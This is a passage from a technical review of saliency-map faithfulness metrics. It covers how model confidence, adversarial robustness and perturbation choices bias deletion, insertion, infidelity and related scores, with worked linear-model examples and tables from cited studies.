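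But the definition then includes the fill, so black and blur define different kinds of importance. It also requires one ranking to work for every number of pixels. Suppose part A alone gives a confidence of 0.5, and parts B and C alone give 0.1 each. Together B and C give 0.9, while A with either of them gives 0.6. The best single part is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues call the assumption that rules out such cases arguably unrealistic, but reply that any single heat map implicitly makes it. That is a fair reply to people who use other heat maps, but the assumption may still be false of the classifier. If importance instead means something else, such as what the model relies on in the intact photograph, Ra-NEM's lead shows mainly that it optimises the curves better.

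### A case study in breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues show how much these choices matter in a medical setting. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier, a transformer that combines information from the slices of each scan, was only 57% accurate, but a saliency map can still be faithful to a poor classifier.

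They removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four removal methods: a black fill and a white fill, both outside the range of real scans, a fill with the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
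|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every ranking scored about the same as a random one, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. The black fill seems to have ruined the scans whichever patches it covered. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.176 better than random. Someone who used only black patches might have concluded that none of these maps was any good.

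Changing the replacement affected the gap between real and random maps much more than the ranking of methods. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise the change in ranking, but their results show it less clearly. The same two methods led throughout the table, and the differences between them were well within the confidence intervals. Under attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of removals, and Grad-CAM was slightly better on insertion.

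The comparison between families of methods is also uneven, because Grad-CAM explains a particular class, while a map made from attention weights alone is the same for every class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.413 of a pure attention method. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using class information.

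### Ranking methods on one fixed model

When testers compare attribution methods on the same model and images, differences in the scores must come from the maps or from the masks made from them. The effects of distribution shift don't cancel completely, because removing scattered dots disturbs a network differently from removing solid patches. They should cancel better between maps of similar texture, such as maps from two variants of Grad-CAM.

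A tester can check for the remaining effect by scoring a rearranged copy of each map, which has the same speckles or blobs in different places. If the original scores much better than its copy, the texture of the mask can't explain the score. Edge filters and centred blobs are also useful controls, since they show how well a map can score without any information about the model.

If a map scores far better than such controls on many images and with several replacements, that is reasonable evidence that it finds parts of the image to which this model responds. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored better than the random baseline with three of the four replacements, which partly meets this standard. The differences of 0.01 or less between those two methods are too small to meet it, so a radiologist choosing between them would do better to treat them as tied.

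## How a model's confidence biases the comparison of standard and robust models

When a removal test compares two models, its scores also depend on how confident each model was in its prediction on the intact image. Nourelahi and colleagues found that this dependence can determine which model appears to have the better saliency maps.

They tested 12 ImageNet networks. Ten were standard and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, and the other two were ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses both unaltered and adversarially altered images. They computed maps for 2,000 images with nine attribution methods, or eight where the architecture didn't allow CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. They counted an image only if both the standard and the robust version of an architecture classified it correctly. The table gives each pair's mean confidence and its mean scores over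 eight methods, with the standard network first.

| Architecture | Confidence | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.074 / 0.030 | 0.582 / 0.333 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.073 / 0.051 | 0.632 / 0.428 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.108 / 0.057 | 0.727 / 0.496 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.135 / 0.054 | 0.780 / 0.579 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.086 / 0.034 | 0.611 / 0.338 |

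In every pair, the robust network scores better on deletion and the standard network scores better on insertion. A network with better maps should score better on both tests. The split also appears when the maps are nearly the same. For a photograph of a pay phone, CAM produced similar maps for the standard and the robust GoogLeNet, but the robust network's map scored better on deletion and the standard network's scored better on insertion.

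The two localisation scores, which compare a map with a box drawn around the object, gave a different result. Robust networks scored significantly higher than standard ones with the three gradient-based methods, but the difference was not significant with CAM-based or perturbation-based methods. On ResNet-50, the highest-scoring pixel of the plain gradient map fell inside the box for 64.5% of images with standard training and 86.2% with adversarial training. For Grad-CAM, the figure was 92.0% with both. Some perturbation-based methods showed opposite trends. On weakly supervised localisation, RISE did better on the robust network in all five pairs, while two methods that search for the region with the greatest effect on confidence did worse in all five.

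Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that robust networks are more explainable with gradient-based methods, by which they mean that the saliency maps score better on their metrics. This conclusion rests on localisation scores, so it is evidence about plausibility. Those scores had almost no correlation with deletion or insertion scores (between −0.10 and 0.18).

### How starting confidence scales the scores

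The researchers suspected that the deletion and insertion tests mostly measured confidence. The Spearman rank correlation between a network's mean confidence and its mean deletion score was 0.88. For individual images, pooled over ten networks and all the methods, it was 0.78. Insertion and deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86. A high insertion score is good but a high deletion score is bad, so a map that does well on one test tends to do badly on the other.

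The correlation across networks is weak evidence because standard and robust networks differ in many ways besides confidence. But the five standard networks also rank in the same order by confidence and by deletion score. The two AdvProp networks correctly classified 69% and 74% of attacked images, more than any of the purely adversarially trained networks, but had high mean confidences (0.91 and 0.90). Their deletion scores (0.112 and 0.121) were close to the standard ResNet-50's 0.108 and far from the robust ResNet-50's 0.057. This suggests that confidence affects the deletion score more than robustness does, although a stronger attack might show that the AdvProp networks are less robust than they seem.

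The cause is simple arithmetic. Let $q$ be the model's confidence in the intact image and $r_k$ the fraction of it that remains after $k$ of $K$ steps, so that $P_c(x^{(k)}) = q\,r_k$. The deletion score is then

$$\text{Del} = q \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{k-1} + r_k}{2}$$

If two models lose the same fraction of their confidence at every step, the sum is the same for both, and their scores differ only because $q$ differs. The same holds for insertion if $r_k$ is instead the fraction of the final confidence that the model has regained.

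Suppose that the standard and robust ResNet-50 start at their mean confidences of 0.89 and 0.56, and that their maps rank the pixels equally well. As pixels are removed, each model's confidence goes through 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0 times its starting value. As pixels are restored, it goes through 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1 times that value. For both models, the area under the relative curve is 0.3375 for removal and 0.6625 for restoration.

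| Model | Starting confidence | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.89 | **0.300** | **0.590** |
| Robust | 0.56 | **0.189** | **0.371** |

The robust model scores better on deletion and the standard model scores better on insertion, even though neither has the better ranking. Even a single curve can favor either model, depending on how it is scored. AOPC measures the average drop in confidence, and a larger drop counts as better. It favors the standard model, with a drop of 0.590 compared with 0.371 for the robust one.

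Scaling roughly predicts the size of the real differences but doesn't fully explain them. The standard ResNet-50 is 1.59 times as confident as the robust one, so scaling alone would make both its insertion and deletion scores 1.59 times as large. The actual ratios are 1.47 for insertion and 1.89 for deletion, so the relative curves must also differ.

If differences in confidence cause the conflict between the two tests, the conflict should largely disappear when the network stays fixed, and for ResNet-50 it does. The rank correlation between the nine methods' mean insertion and deletion scores is about −0.05 on the standard network and −0.16 on the robust one, compared with the pooled figure of 0.86. The pooled figure therefore does not show that the best methods for insertion are the worst for deletion on any one network.

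The link with confidence can also be weak within a single model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports correlations between confidence and deletion score ranging from −0.38 to +0.25 across four combinations of text model and language, using 1,000 short user requests. If confidence only scaled the deletion curve, the correlations would tend to be positive, so in some of these models the curve's shape must have changed with confidence enough to cancel or reverse the effect.

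### Why robust models are less confident

Robust models' lower confidence extends beyond these five architectures. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from a public leaderboard with conventionally trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust models were generally less confident even on unaltered images, whether or not their predictions were correct. The few robust ImageNet models available were also less over-confident than their standard counterparts.

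The linear classifier suggests why adversarial training lowers confidence. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary lowers the classifier's margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If the lowered margin is negative, the attack has succeeded, and doubling all the weights would make the margin twice as negative and increase the loss. Many attacks succeed during adversarial training, which favors small weights and therefore small logits and low confidence. In standard training, the model soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and larger logits can then keep reducing the loss. The argument should apply at least in part to deep networks, since confident mistakes on altered images also increase their loss in adversarial training.

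*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that standard networks tended to be over-confident on the images that were easiest to attack. On ImageNet, however, predictions for these images were relatively well calibrated, meaning that the network's confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

A model's architecture can also affect its confidence. Grabinski and colleagues found that two unusual designs, one of which combined three networks, gave low confidence with or without adversarial training. The choice of activation function and pooling layer also seemed to affect confidence. Comparisons of saliency maps between architectures can therefore have the same bias, even if all the models had standard training.

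### Dividing by the starting confidence

The obvious fix is to divide each score by the model's confidence on the intact image. In the constructed ResNet-50 example, both models then score 0.3375 on deletion and 0.6625 on insertion, so they correctly tie.

Dividing the mean scores of Nourelahi and colleagues by the mean confidences changes their result considerably. The robust network now wins on insertion in all five pairs, and still wins on deletion in four, with GoogLeNet the exception. This is only a rough correction, because the mean of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of two means, and one would ideally divide image by image. The averages also hide large differences between attribution methods. These are the insertion scores for ResNet-50:

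| Method | Standard | Robust | Standard ÷ 0.89 | Robust ÷ 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.630 | 0.530 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.800 | 0.466 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| RISE | 0.819 | 0.469 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

After the division, the robust network scores better than the standard one with gradient-based methods and worse with Grad-CAM and RISE. This could be because gradients describe the robust network more faithfully, or because the pixels restored using gradient maps tend to be scattered and a robust network may handle such images better.

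Dividing by the starting confidence would correct the comparison only if low confidence shrank the whole curve by the same factor, which isn't how softmax works. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes has a leading logit that exceeds all the others by 10, and this lead falls to 8, 6, 3 and 0 as the test removes pixels. The model starts at a confidence of 0.96 and has a deletion score of 0.38. Dividing all its logits by 1.25 doesn't change the predictions or the ranking of pixels by logit gradient, so the maps are exactly as good as before. But the starting confidence falls to 0.75 and the deletion score to 0.22. Dividing each score by the starting confidence gives 0.40 for the original model and 0.29 for the softened one. The softened model still appears to have better maps, because softmax makes its confidence fall proportionally faster.

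Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, used a variant of this repair to compare vision transformers. They state that deletion or insertion curves from models with different calibration can't be compared directly, so they rescale each model's average curve to a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 before computing the area. This also corrects for models that keep some confidence in a blank image, but it doesn't remove the differences in shape that softmax causes. Because they average before rescaling, the images with the most confident predictions also have the most influence on the curve.

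### Using logits or matching calibration

Recording logits avoids the distortion from softmax. In the last example, the class's logit lead over the other classes falls to 80%, 60%, 30% and 0% of its starting value in both versions of the model, so both get a relative score of 0.55. The tester should record this lead rather than the class's own logit, because adding the same number to every logit would change the class's own logit as a fraction of its starting value, even though the predictions stay the same.

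Using logits removes the effect of the softmax function and, after division, the effect of overall scale, but two models' curves still may not be comparable in every respect. For example, one model's lead may fall steadily while another's stays high and then collapses. Many readers also care more about the prediction than the logit, and a fall in the lead from 10 to 8 hardly affects the prediction.

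The logarithm of the probability is a common compromise. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses it to test saliency maps for a model that answers questions about images. It records the average log-likelihood of the model's own answer, rescaled so that the blank image and the intact image mark the ends of the scale. But logarithms depend on ratios, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a fall from 90% to 9%. The score can therefore depend heavily on the part of the curve where the model no longer makes its original prediction.

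The tester can also adjust the models' confidence before the test. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number $T$, chosen to make the model's probabilities fit a validation set as well as possible. $T$ is above 1 for an over-confident model and between 0 and 1 for an under-confident one. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives another reason to calibrate, as it found that some models trained to be robust appeared to resist attacks only because of their extreme confidence. This apparent robustness dropped significantly after temperature scaling.

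Calibration won't equalize the models' starting confidence, though, because a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the two ResNet-50 networks are 76% and 56% accurate on ImageNet. The tester could instead choose $T$ to give both models the same mean confidence, but at least one of them would then be miscalibrated. The models' starting confidence would still differ on individual images, and a temperature chosen on intact images may be wrong for half-deleted ones.

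Poolpol and colleagues point out that the comparison also depends on which class the tester follows. When a model misclassifies an image, it starts with less confidence in the correct class than in the predicted one. Robust models usually misclassify more images, so following the correct class widens the gap between the models. Nourelahi and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by using only correctly classified images. With 2,000 randomly chosen images instead, RISE's insertion score fell from 0.819 to 0.587 for the standard ResNet-50 and from 0.469 to 0.267 for the robust one, which is a larger relative drop for the robust model.

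### Comparing each model with its own baseline

A random baseline shows how quickly a model loses confidence when the ranking contains no information. The tester can subtract this baseline or divide by it, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a random order gives a relative area of 0.5 for both models in the constructed ResNet-50 example, so that their random deletion scores are 0.445 and 0.280. The maps improve on these by 0.145 for the standard model and 0.091 for the robust one, so subtraction still favours the more confident model. Dividing each map's score by the random score gives 0.675 for both models.

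Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of Nourelahi and colleagues on adversarially trained vision transformers. The closest evidence comes from pruning, which removes weights from a trained network. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it to recover accuracy. As a control, Zhang fine-tuned the original model without pruning. The scores are averages over 2,000 images:

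| Model | Confidence | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion ÷ confidence | Deletion ÷ confidence | Deletion in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.216 | 0.770 | 0.265 | 0.394 |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.889 | 0.708 | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.223 | 0.385 |
| 90% pruned and fine-tuned | 0.591 | 0.354 | 0.084 | 0.577 | 0.131 | 0.093 |

Fine-tuning alone raised both confidence and the insertion score, although accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. Dividing the insertion score by confidence removes most of its gain, so the scaling problem affects vision transformers too.

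That division fails for the pruned model, whose deletion score is far better than the original model's even after the correction. The problem appears only in comparison with a random baseline. Removing pixels in random order gives 0.093, so the map does hardly any better than chance. The pruned model loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed, and Zhang concludes that the low deletion score reflects this fragility.

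The two corrections can also rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Zhang removed 70% of another model's weights and trained the rest to imitate the original model's outputs. The pruned model's insertion score exceeded the random baseline by 0.05 more than the original's did, but its insertion score divided by confidence was lower (0.738 against 0.770). Someone who reported only one correction could therefore claim that pruning had made the maps better or worse, depending on which one they chose.

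A random baseline doesn't remove the conflict between insertion and deletion either. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested a standard network, a network trained on noisy images and a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty about its own weights. It recorded accuracy instead of confidence and divided each model's results by its random baseline. On CIFAR-10, every attribution method except Grad-CAM beat the random baseline on deletion, but only Grad-CAM beat it on insertion. Confidence can't have scaled these curves directly, so something else must also make the two tests disagree. One likely candidate is the texture of the maps, since removing scattered pixels disturbs a network differently from removing a compact region. *EvalAttAI* applied Grad-CAM to the first convolutional layer instead of a late one, so its Grad-CAM results may not be typical.

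Even a perfect correction for confidence and fragility would leave a more basic difference. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate it with two linear models of four features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With all features present, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct saliency map for each. Removing features in the correct order lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The second model scores better only because it relies on fewer features. Robust models could gain the same advantage if adversarial training makes them rely on fewer parts of the image, regardless of how faithful their maps are.

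Edin and colleagues therefore compare each map with the best and worst possible removal orders for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

After the correction, both linear models score 1. On short restaurant reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and far below it for the second. The correction often changed which language model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. This casts doubt on eleven studies Edin and colleagues found at leading venues that compare uncorrected scores between models.

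Finding the best and worst orders takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries every possible order, and the approximate one needs about $BN^2$ runs of the model for $N$ features, where $B$ is the number of candidate orders it keeps at each step. A $B$ of 5 was enough for four of the five text datasets, but the fifth needed 1,000. Even with $B = 5$, an image cut into 196 patches would need nearly 200,000 runs. The correction also has the same problems as removal, since the best order may score well because of how the model reacts to strange inputs.

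Differences in the shape of the curve can also favour one model on both tests. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a small vision transformer had less than half the deletion score of two families of convolutional networks, and the highest insertion score. A difference in starting confidence alone would have helped it on one test and hurt it on the other. However, its maps came from attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights and so doesn't apply to convolutional networks. The result could be due to the model, the attribution method or both.

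### Ranking methods within one model

Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using insertion and deletion to compare models with different confidence distributions. They don't follow this advice consistently, since they count insertion among the reasons for naming an AdvProp network the best all-rounder. Using these scores to rank attribution methods on one model with the same images is safer, because every method then starts from the same confidences and has the same best and worst possible scores. Edin and colleagues' correction can't change the order of the methods on a single input. It can change the order of their average scores, because it weights inputs differently, but in practice it reordered methods much less than it reordered models.

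The resulting ranking applies only to the model that produced it. On the standard ResNet-50, RISE had the best insertion score of the nine methods and the plain gradient had the worst. On the robust ResNet-50, the plain gradient beat RISE, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients took the top two places after coming seventh and eighth on the standard network. The robust model's lower confidence in the intact images can't explain this reversal by scaling all the scores equally, because that would leave their order unchanged. An engineer who switches from a standard model to a robust one would have to retest the attribution methods, and the new ranking still wouldn't show which model has the more faithful maps.

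## How resistance to perturbation distorts faithfulness scores

Two models that are equally confident about an intact image may react differently when it is altered. Many faithfulness tests give a saliency map a high score if altering its top-ranked pixels changes the model's output a lot. Adversarial training makes the output change as little as possible, so these tests seem bound to give robust models low scores, however accurate their maps are.

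Resistance to perturbation can lower a robust model's faithfulness scores when the test's alterations are as small as those used in training, although some tests favour robust models instead. Removal tests change pixels by far more than adversarial training covers, so we can't assume that this resistance lowers scores on them too.

### Small steps on a linear model

Linear models make this easy to check, because their correct saliency map is known to be the weights. For example, a standard model might have weights (3, −2, 1) and a robust model (0.6, 0, 0.1), with each model's weights used as its map. Shifting every input value by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the output reduces the output by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.6 for the standard model and 0.07 for the robust one. A test that scores maps by the size of this fall gives the standard model's map a score almost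 nine times as high, although both maps are correct.

Deep networks show a similar gap. Lunk and colleagues measured the average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient, which determines the worst-case change in output for very small steps, and found that it was lower in adversarially trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even training with a small perturbation bound lowered it significantly, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on unaltered images and still get very different scores from a test that uses tiny steps.

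A small change in output doesn't always mean that a model is robust, though. Dividing the standard model's weights by ten gives (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), and the worst-case step now changes the output by only 0.06, less than for the robust model. But the output keeps the same sign for every input, so the predictions are unchanged and the model is as easy to fool as before. Raw output changes depend on both robustness and the scale of the output, just as deletion scores depend on both the quality of a map and the model's confidence.

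### Infidelity favours the robust model

Infidelity, the average squared gap between the change a map predicts and the change that occurs, has the opposite bias. If the perturbation $I$ adds independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every input value, the infidelity of a map $\phi$ for a linear model with weights $w$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(I \cdot \phi - I \cdot w)^2\big] = \sigma^2 \|\phi - w\|_2^2$$

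Exact maps correctly get the same infidelity, 0, on both models. But an empty map, which gives every input a score of zero, has an infidelity of $14\sigma^2$ on the standard model and $0.37\sigma^2$ on the robust one. Its score is 38 times better on the robust model, although it contains no information about either. The empty map for the robust model even scores better than a mostly correct map for the standard model, (3, 0, 1), which misses only the second weight and has an infidelity of $4\sigma^2$.

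Dividing by the average squared change in the output removes this effect. The empty map then scores 1 on both models, and the map with one missing weight scores 0.29.

The results of Yeh and colleagues illustrate the scale problem. The infidelity of the gradient multiplied by the input was 15.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet, but this does not mean the method is 64 times more faithful on ImageNet. The networks, images and perturbations all differed, and infidelity has no fixed unit that would make the two numbers comparable.

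Yeh and colleagues also report that adversarial training lowered the infidelity of gradient explanations, and they describe the explanations as more faithful. They may be, but infidelity can also fall just because the model's output changes less. Suppose the gradient of a standard model predicts that the output will fall by 1, and it falls by 0.5. The squared error is 0.25. For a robust model whose predicted and actual falls are a tenth as large, 0.1 and 0.05, the squared error is 0.0025. The infidelity is a hundred times lower, but the predicted change is still twice the actual change.

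If the robust model's output instead fell by 0.09, the gradient would really be a better guide, because the model would be closer to linear over this distance. The error divided by the squared change would be 0.01, compared with 1 for the standard model. Robust training could well have this effect, and the corrected score would show it. Although the improvement would come from a change in the model, the map would be more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

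Infidelity can also use larger perturbations. Sarpong and Commey point out that Gaussian perturbations test how a model responds to noise, while sparse ones test how it responds to losing features. The scale of the model's output affects infidelity in both cases, because the score squares an error measured in units of that output.

### Adding the saliency map to the image

Nielsen and colleagues proposed the EvalAttAI test to avoid the unfamiliar images that deletion and insertion produce. It adds a scaled-down saliency map $a$ to the image, measures the model's accuracy, and repeats:

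$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

Perturbation tests change the pixels with high saliency scores most. A map rates better if the model's accuracy falls faster, because this suggests that the map gives high scores to the pixels that matter.

They used it to compare six attribution methods on the standard, noise-trained and Bayesian networks from their deletion and insertion tests. The networks were 84%, 70% and 68% accurate, respectively, on CIFAR-10 validation images. They also trained the three networks on small medical images of colon tissue, skin and blood cells.

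For all three models on CIFAR-10, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were the top two methods and Grad-CAM was last. Across the four datasets, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat a map of random noise. Nielsen and colleagues found no general advantage for robust models, even though those models had more plausible maps, but they concluded that the Bayesian models were more explainable than the others when used with the plain gradient.

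The linear models show why such a comparison is difficult. Adding 0.1 times the exact map changes the output by $0.1\|w\|_2^2$, which is 1.4 for the standard model and 0.037 for the robust one. Larger weights both enlarge the map and make the model respond more to it. Scaling both maps to the same length would reduce the ratio between these changes from 38 to about 6, but the published formula multiplies every map by the same $\varepsilon$ without rescaling it first. The Bayesian models may therefore have scored well with the plain gradient because their gradients were large.

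The formula also seems to have the wrong sign. Nielsen and colleagues describe gradient maps as gradients of the class score. Adding such a gradient to an image raises the score, at least for small steps, as it does by 1.4 in the linear example. Accuracy should then stay the same or improve, but it fell with the two best methods. Their code may have used the gradient of the loss instead, which points in the direction that increases the model's error. They do write that gradient-based methods come directly from the loss function.

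The sign also matters for the ranking. The researchers wrote their own code for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad and took the other four methods from the Captum software library. If the two sets of maps had opposite signs, this alone could explain why only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. Whether the signs differed is unclear from the paper's description, and is worth checking before relying on the ranking.

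Even with consistent signs, the test would favour the plain gradient. A small step along the gradient changes the output more than any other step of the same Euclidean length, so a method that computes anything else starts at a disadvantage. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output rather than how steeply the output changes with the pixel, and adding a contribution to a pixel value has no clear meaning. For example, if preprocessing codes dark pixels as negative numbers, the gradient multiplied by the input has opposite signs on a dark and a bright pixel with the same weight. Adding the map then raises the output through one pixel and lowers it through the other. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing these two kinds of map separately.

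The random baseline causes a further problem when the models differ. Nielsen and colleagues divided each model's accuracy after adding a saliency map by its accuracy after adding a map of Gaussian noise, the kind of disturbance the noise-trained model learned to resist. If a gradient map reduces the accuracy of both models to 40%, while the noise map reduces it to 50% for the standard model and 70% for the noise-trained one, the normalised scores are 0.80 and 0.57. The noise-trained model then appears to have the more faithful map because it stays more accurate under the baseline noise.

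We can infer little from the EvalAttAI results about how adversarially trained models would score, because none of the models tested had adversarial training, and resistance to noise is a much weaker property than resistance to adversarial attack. In a linear model with $d$ weights of equal size, independent noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in each input typically moves the output by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ times the size of a weight, because most of the changes cancel out. An adversary who can move each input by $\varepsilon$ can make all the changes add up, which moves the output by $\varepsilon d$ times the size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the adversary moves the output about 55 times as far as the noise does.

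### Restoring adversarially perturbed pixels

Nieradzik and colleagues developed a small-perturbation test that uses the saliency map only to choose an order. It first attacks the whole image with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \epsilon = \tfrac{1}{255}$$

Here $L$ is the loss. Each pixel value moves by one brightness level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The tester then restores the original values, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and records the model's confidence in the original class. A large area under this confidence curve counts as good because it means restoring the highest-ranked pixels quickly undid the attack.

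The researchers compared 14 attribution methods with an edge detector and a map of random scores. They used five convolutional architectures on ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays, for 15 combinations of model and dataset. Under a sensible metric, the random map should rank last and the edge detector second to last.

| Metric | Edge detector second to last (of 15) | Random map last (of 15) | Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) |
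|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Insertion on a black image | 4 | 11 | 0.35 |
| Insertion on a blurred image | 12 | 12 | 0.43 |
| Restoring perturbed pixels | 15 | 15 | 0.47 |

Only the new metric passed both checks every time. Its confidence curves rose or stayed level in 97% of steps, compared with about 67% for insertion on a black image. However, its lead in consistency over insertion on a blurred image was small relative to how much the agreement varied between pairs of rankings.

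SmoothGrad had the highest average score (0.562), followed by the plain gradient (0.544), while the random map scored 0.281. But the plain gradient had the lowest score of the 14 methods on both versions of insertion, and even the edge detector scored higher on a black image.

This reversal isn't surprising, because the attack comes from the gradient. In a linear model, restoring an input recovers $\epsilon$ times the size of its weight, so the plain gradient map gives the best possible order for restoring inputs. The test can usefully distinguish gradient maps from maps with no information about the model, but it measures where the model is sensitive to this attack, which may differ from what the model relies on in the intact photograph. Standard models respond strongly to changes that no real photograph would contain, so even a tiny change in brightness can be very unusual for the model.

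Nieradzik and colleagues argue that such small changes keep the image close to the training distribution, and show that the histogram of its pixel values hardly changes. But a histogram doesn't record where the changes are, and the attack works because of their pattern. The researchers also used their metric to choose the noise level for SmoothGrad. The map that scored best on it was the one that looked best to them, while the map that scored best on deletion had visible grid artefacts. Agreement with visual judgement is evidence of plausibility, so it doesn't help to establish that the metric measures faithfulness.

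They tested no adversarially trained models, and such models would score well almost automatically. Suppose that both linear models output 1 on the intact input. The attack with steps of 0.1 reduces the outputs to 0.4 and 0.93, and restoring the inputs one at a time gives these areas:

| Order of restoration | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact map | 0.767 | 0.985 |
| Exact map reversed | 0.633 | 0.945 |

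The worst possible order for the robust model scores higher than the best possible order for the standard one, because the robust model's curve starts near the top and has little room to rise. Resistance to perturbation therefore raises this score, whereas it lowers the score in a test that rewards a large fall. Rescaling each model's result between its own worst and best orders, as Edin and colleagues do for removal tests, would give both exact maps a score of 1. But the robust model's raw scores span only 0.04, so rescaling would turn small random fluctuations into large errors.

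### When the attack fails

Nieradzik and colleagues say their test requires an attack that changes the predicted class, and they suggest skipping images where the attack fails. This requirement matters little for most of their standard models. On the chest X-rays, the one-step attack succeeded on 95.8% of images, and a multi-step attack succeeded on every image without changing the ranking of methods.

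Skipping images on which the attack fails could exclude most of a robust model's images. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept its correct prediction on more than half of the images it originally classified correctly, even under an attack with changes eight times as large. The remaining images would be those on which robust training had failed. They may lie unusually close to the boundary between classes, and a map that does well on them may do badly on the rest. A standard model would keep nearly all its images, so the two models would also be tested on different images unless the tester used only those on which both attacks had succeeded.

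Images whose predicted class doesn't change under attack don't strictly need to be skipped, because the score uses confidence instead of the predicted class. An attack that lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 still produces a curve, and such images can help rank attribution methods on one robust model. But if confidence only falls from 0.90 to 0.89, every order gives almost the same area, and the image provides hardly any information about the map.

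The tester could also strengthen the attack until it works. Nieradzik and colleagues found that larger perturbations made the curves less steady, much like deletion and insertion curves. They describe deletion as a special case of their attack, with $\epsilon = 255/255$ and every pixel pushed towards black. A larger $\epsilon$ might suit a robust model better than a standard one, since a model trained on changes of 8/255 has seen many images altered that much. But if the tester uses 1/255 for the standard model and 8/255 for the robust one, the test measures the two models' behaviour at different distances from the image.

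### Large perturbations

Removing a pixel can change its value by many times the training bound, and a model that resists changes within the bound may not resist larger ones. Suppose a model's output stays at 1 while a pixel darkens by up to 0.1, then falls steadily to 0 as the darkening reaches 0.3. A small-perturbation test finds no response, but a removal test that darkens the pixel by 0.5 finds the largest response possible. Another model might not respond to either test. Both models would count as robust within a bound of 0.1, so one has to measure how a robust model reacts to missing pixels.

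Robust networks reacted strongly to missing pixels in both the deletion tests of Nourelahi and colleagues and the grey-background tests of Moayeri and colleagues, so the available measurements don't support the idea that robust models ignore masks.

Further evidence comes from Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*. They measured how well a saliency map finds a region that destroys the prediction when removed and preserves it when kept. Their relevance score $R$ is the harmonic mean of the preservation score $P$ and one minus the deletion score $D$:

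$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{1 - D}\right)$$

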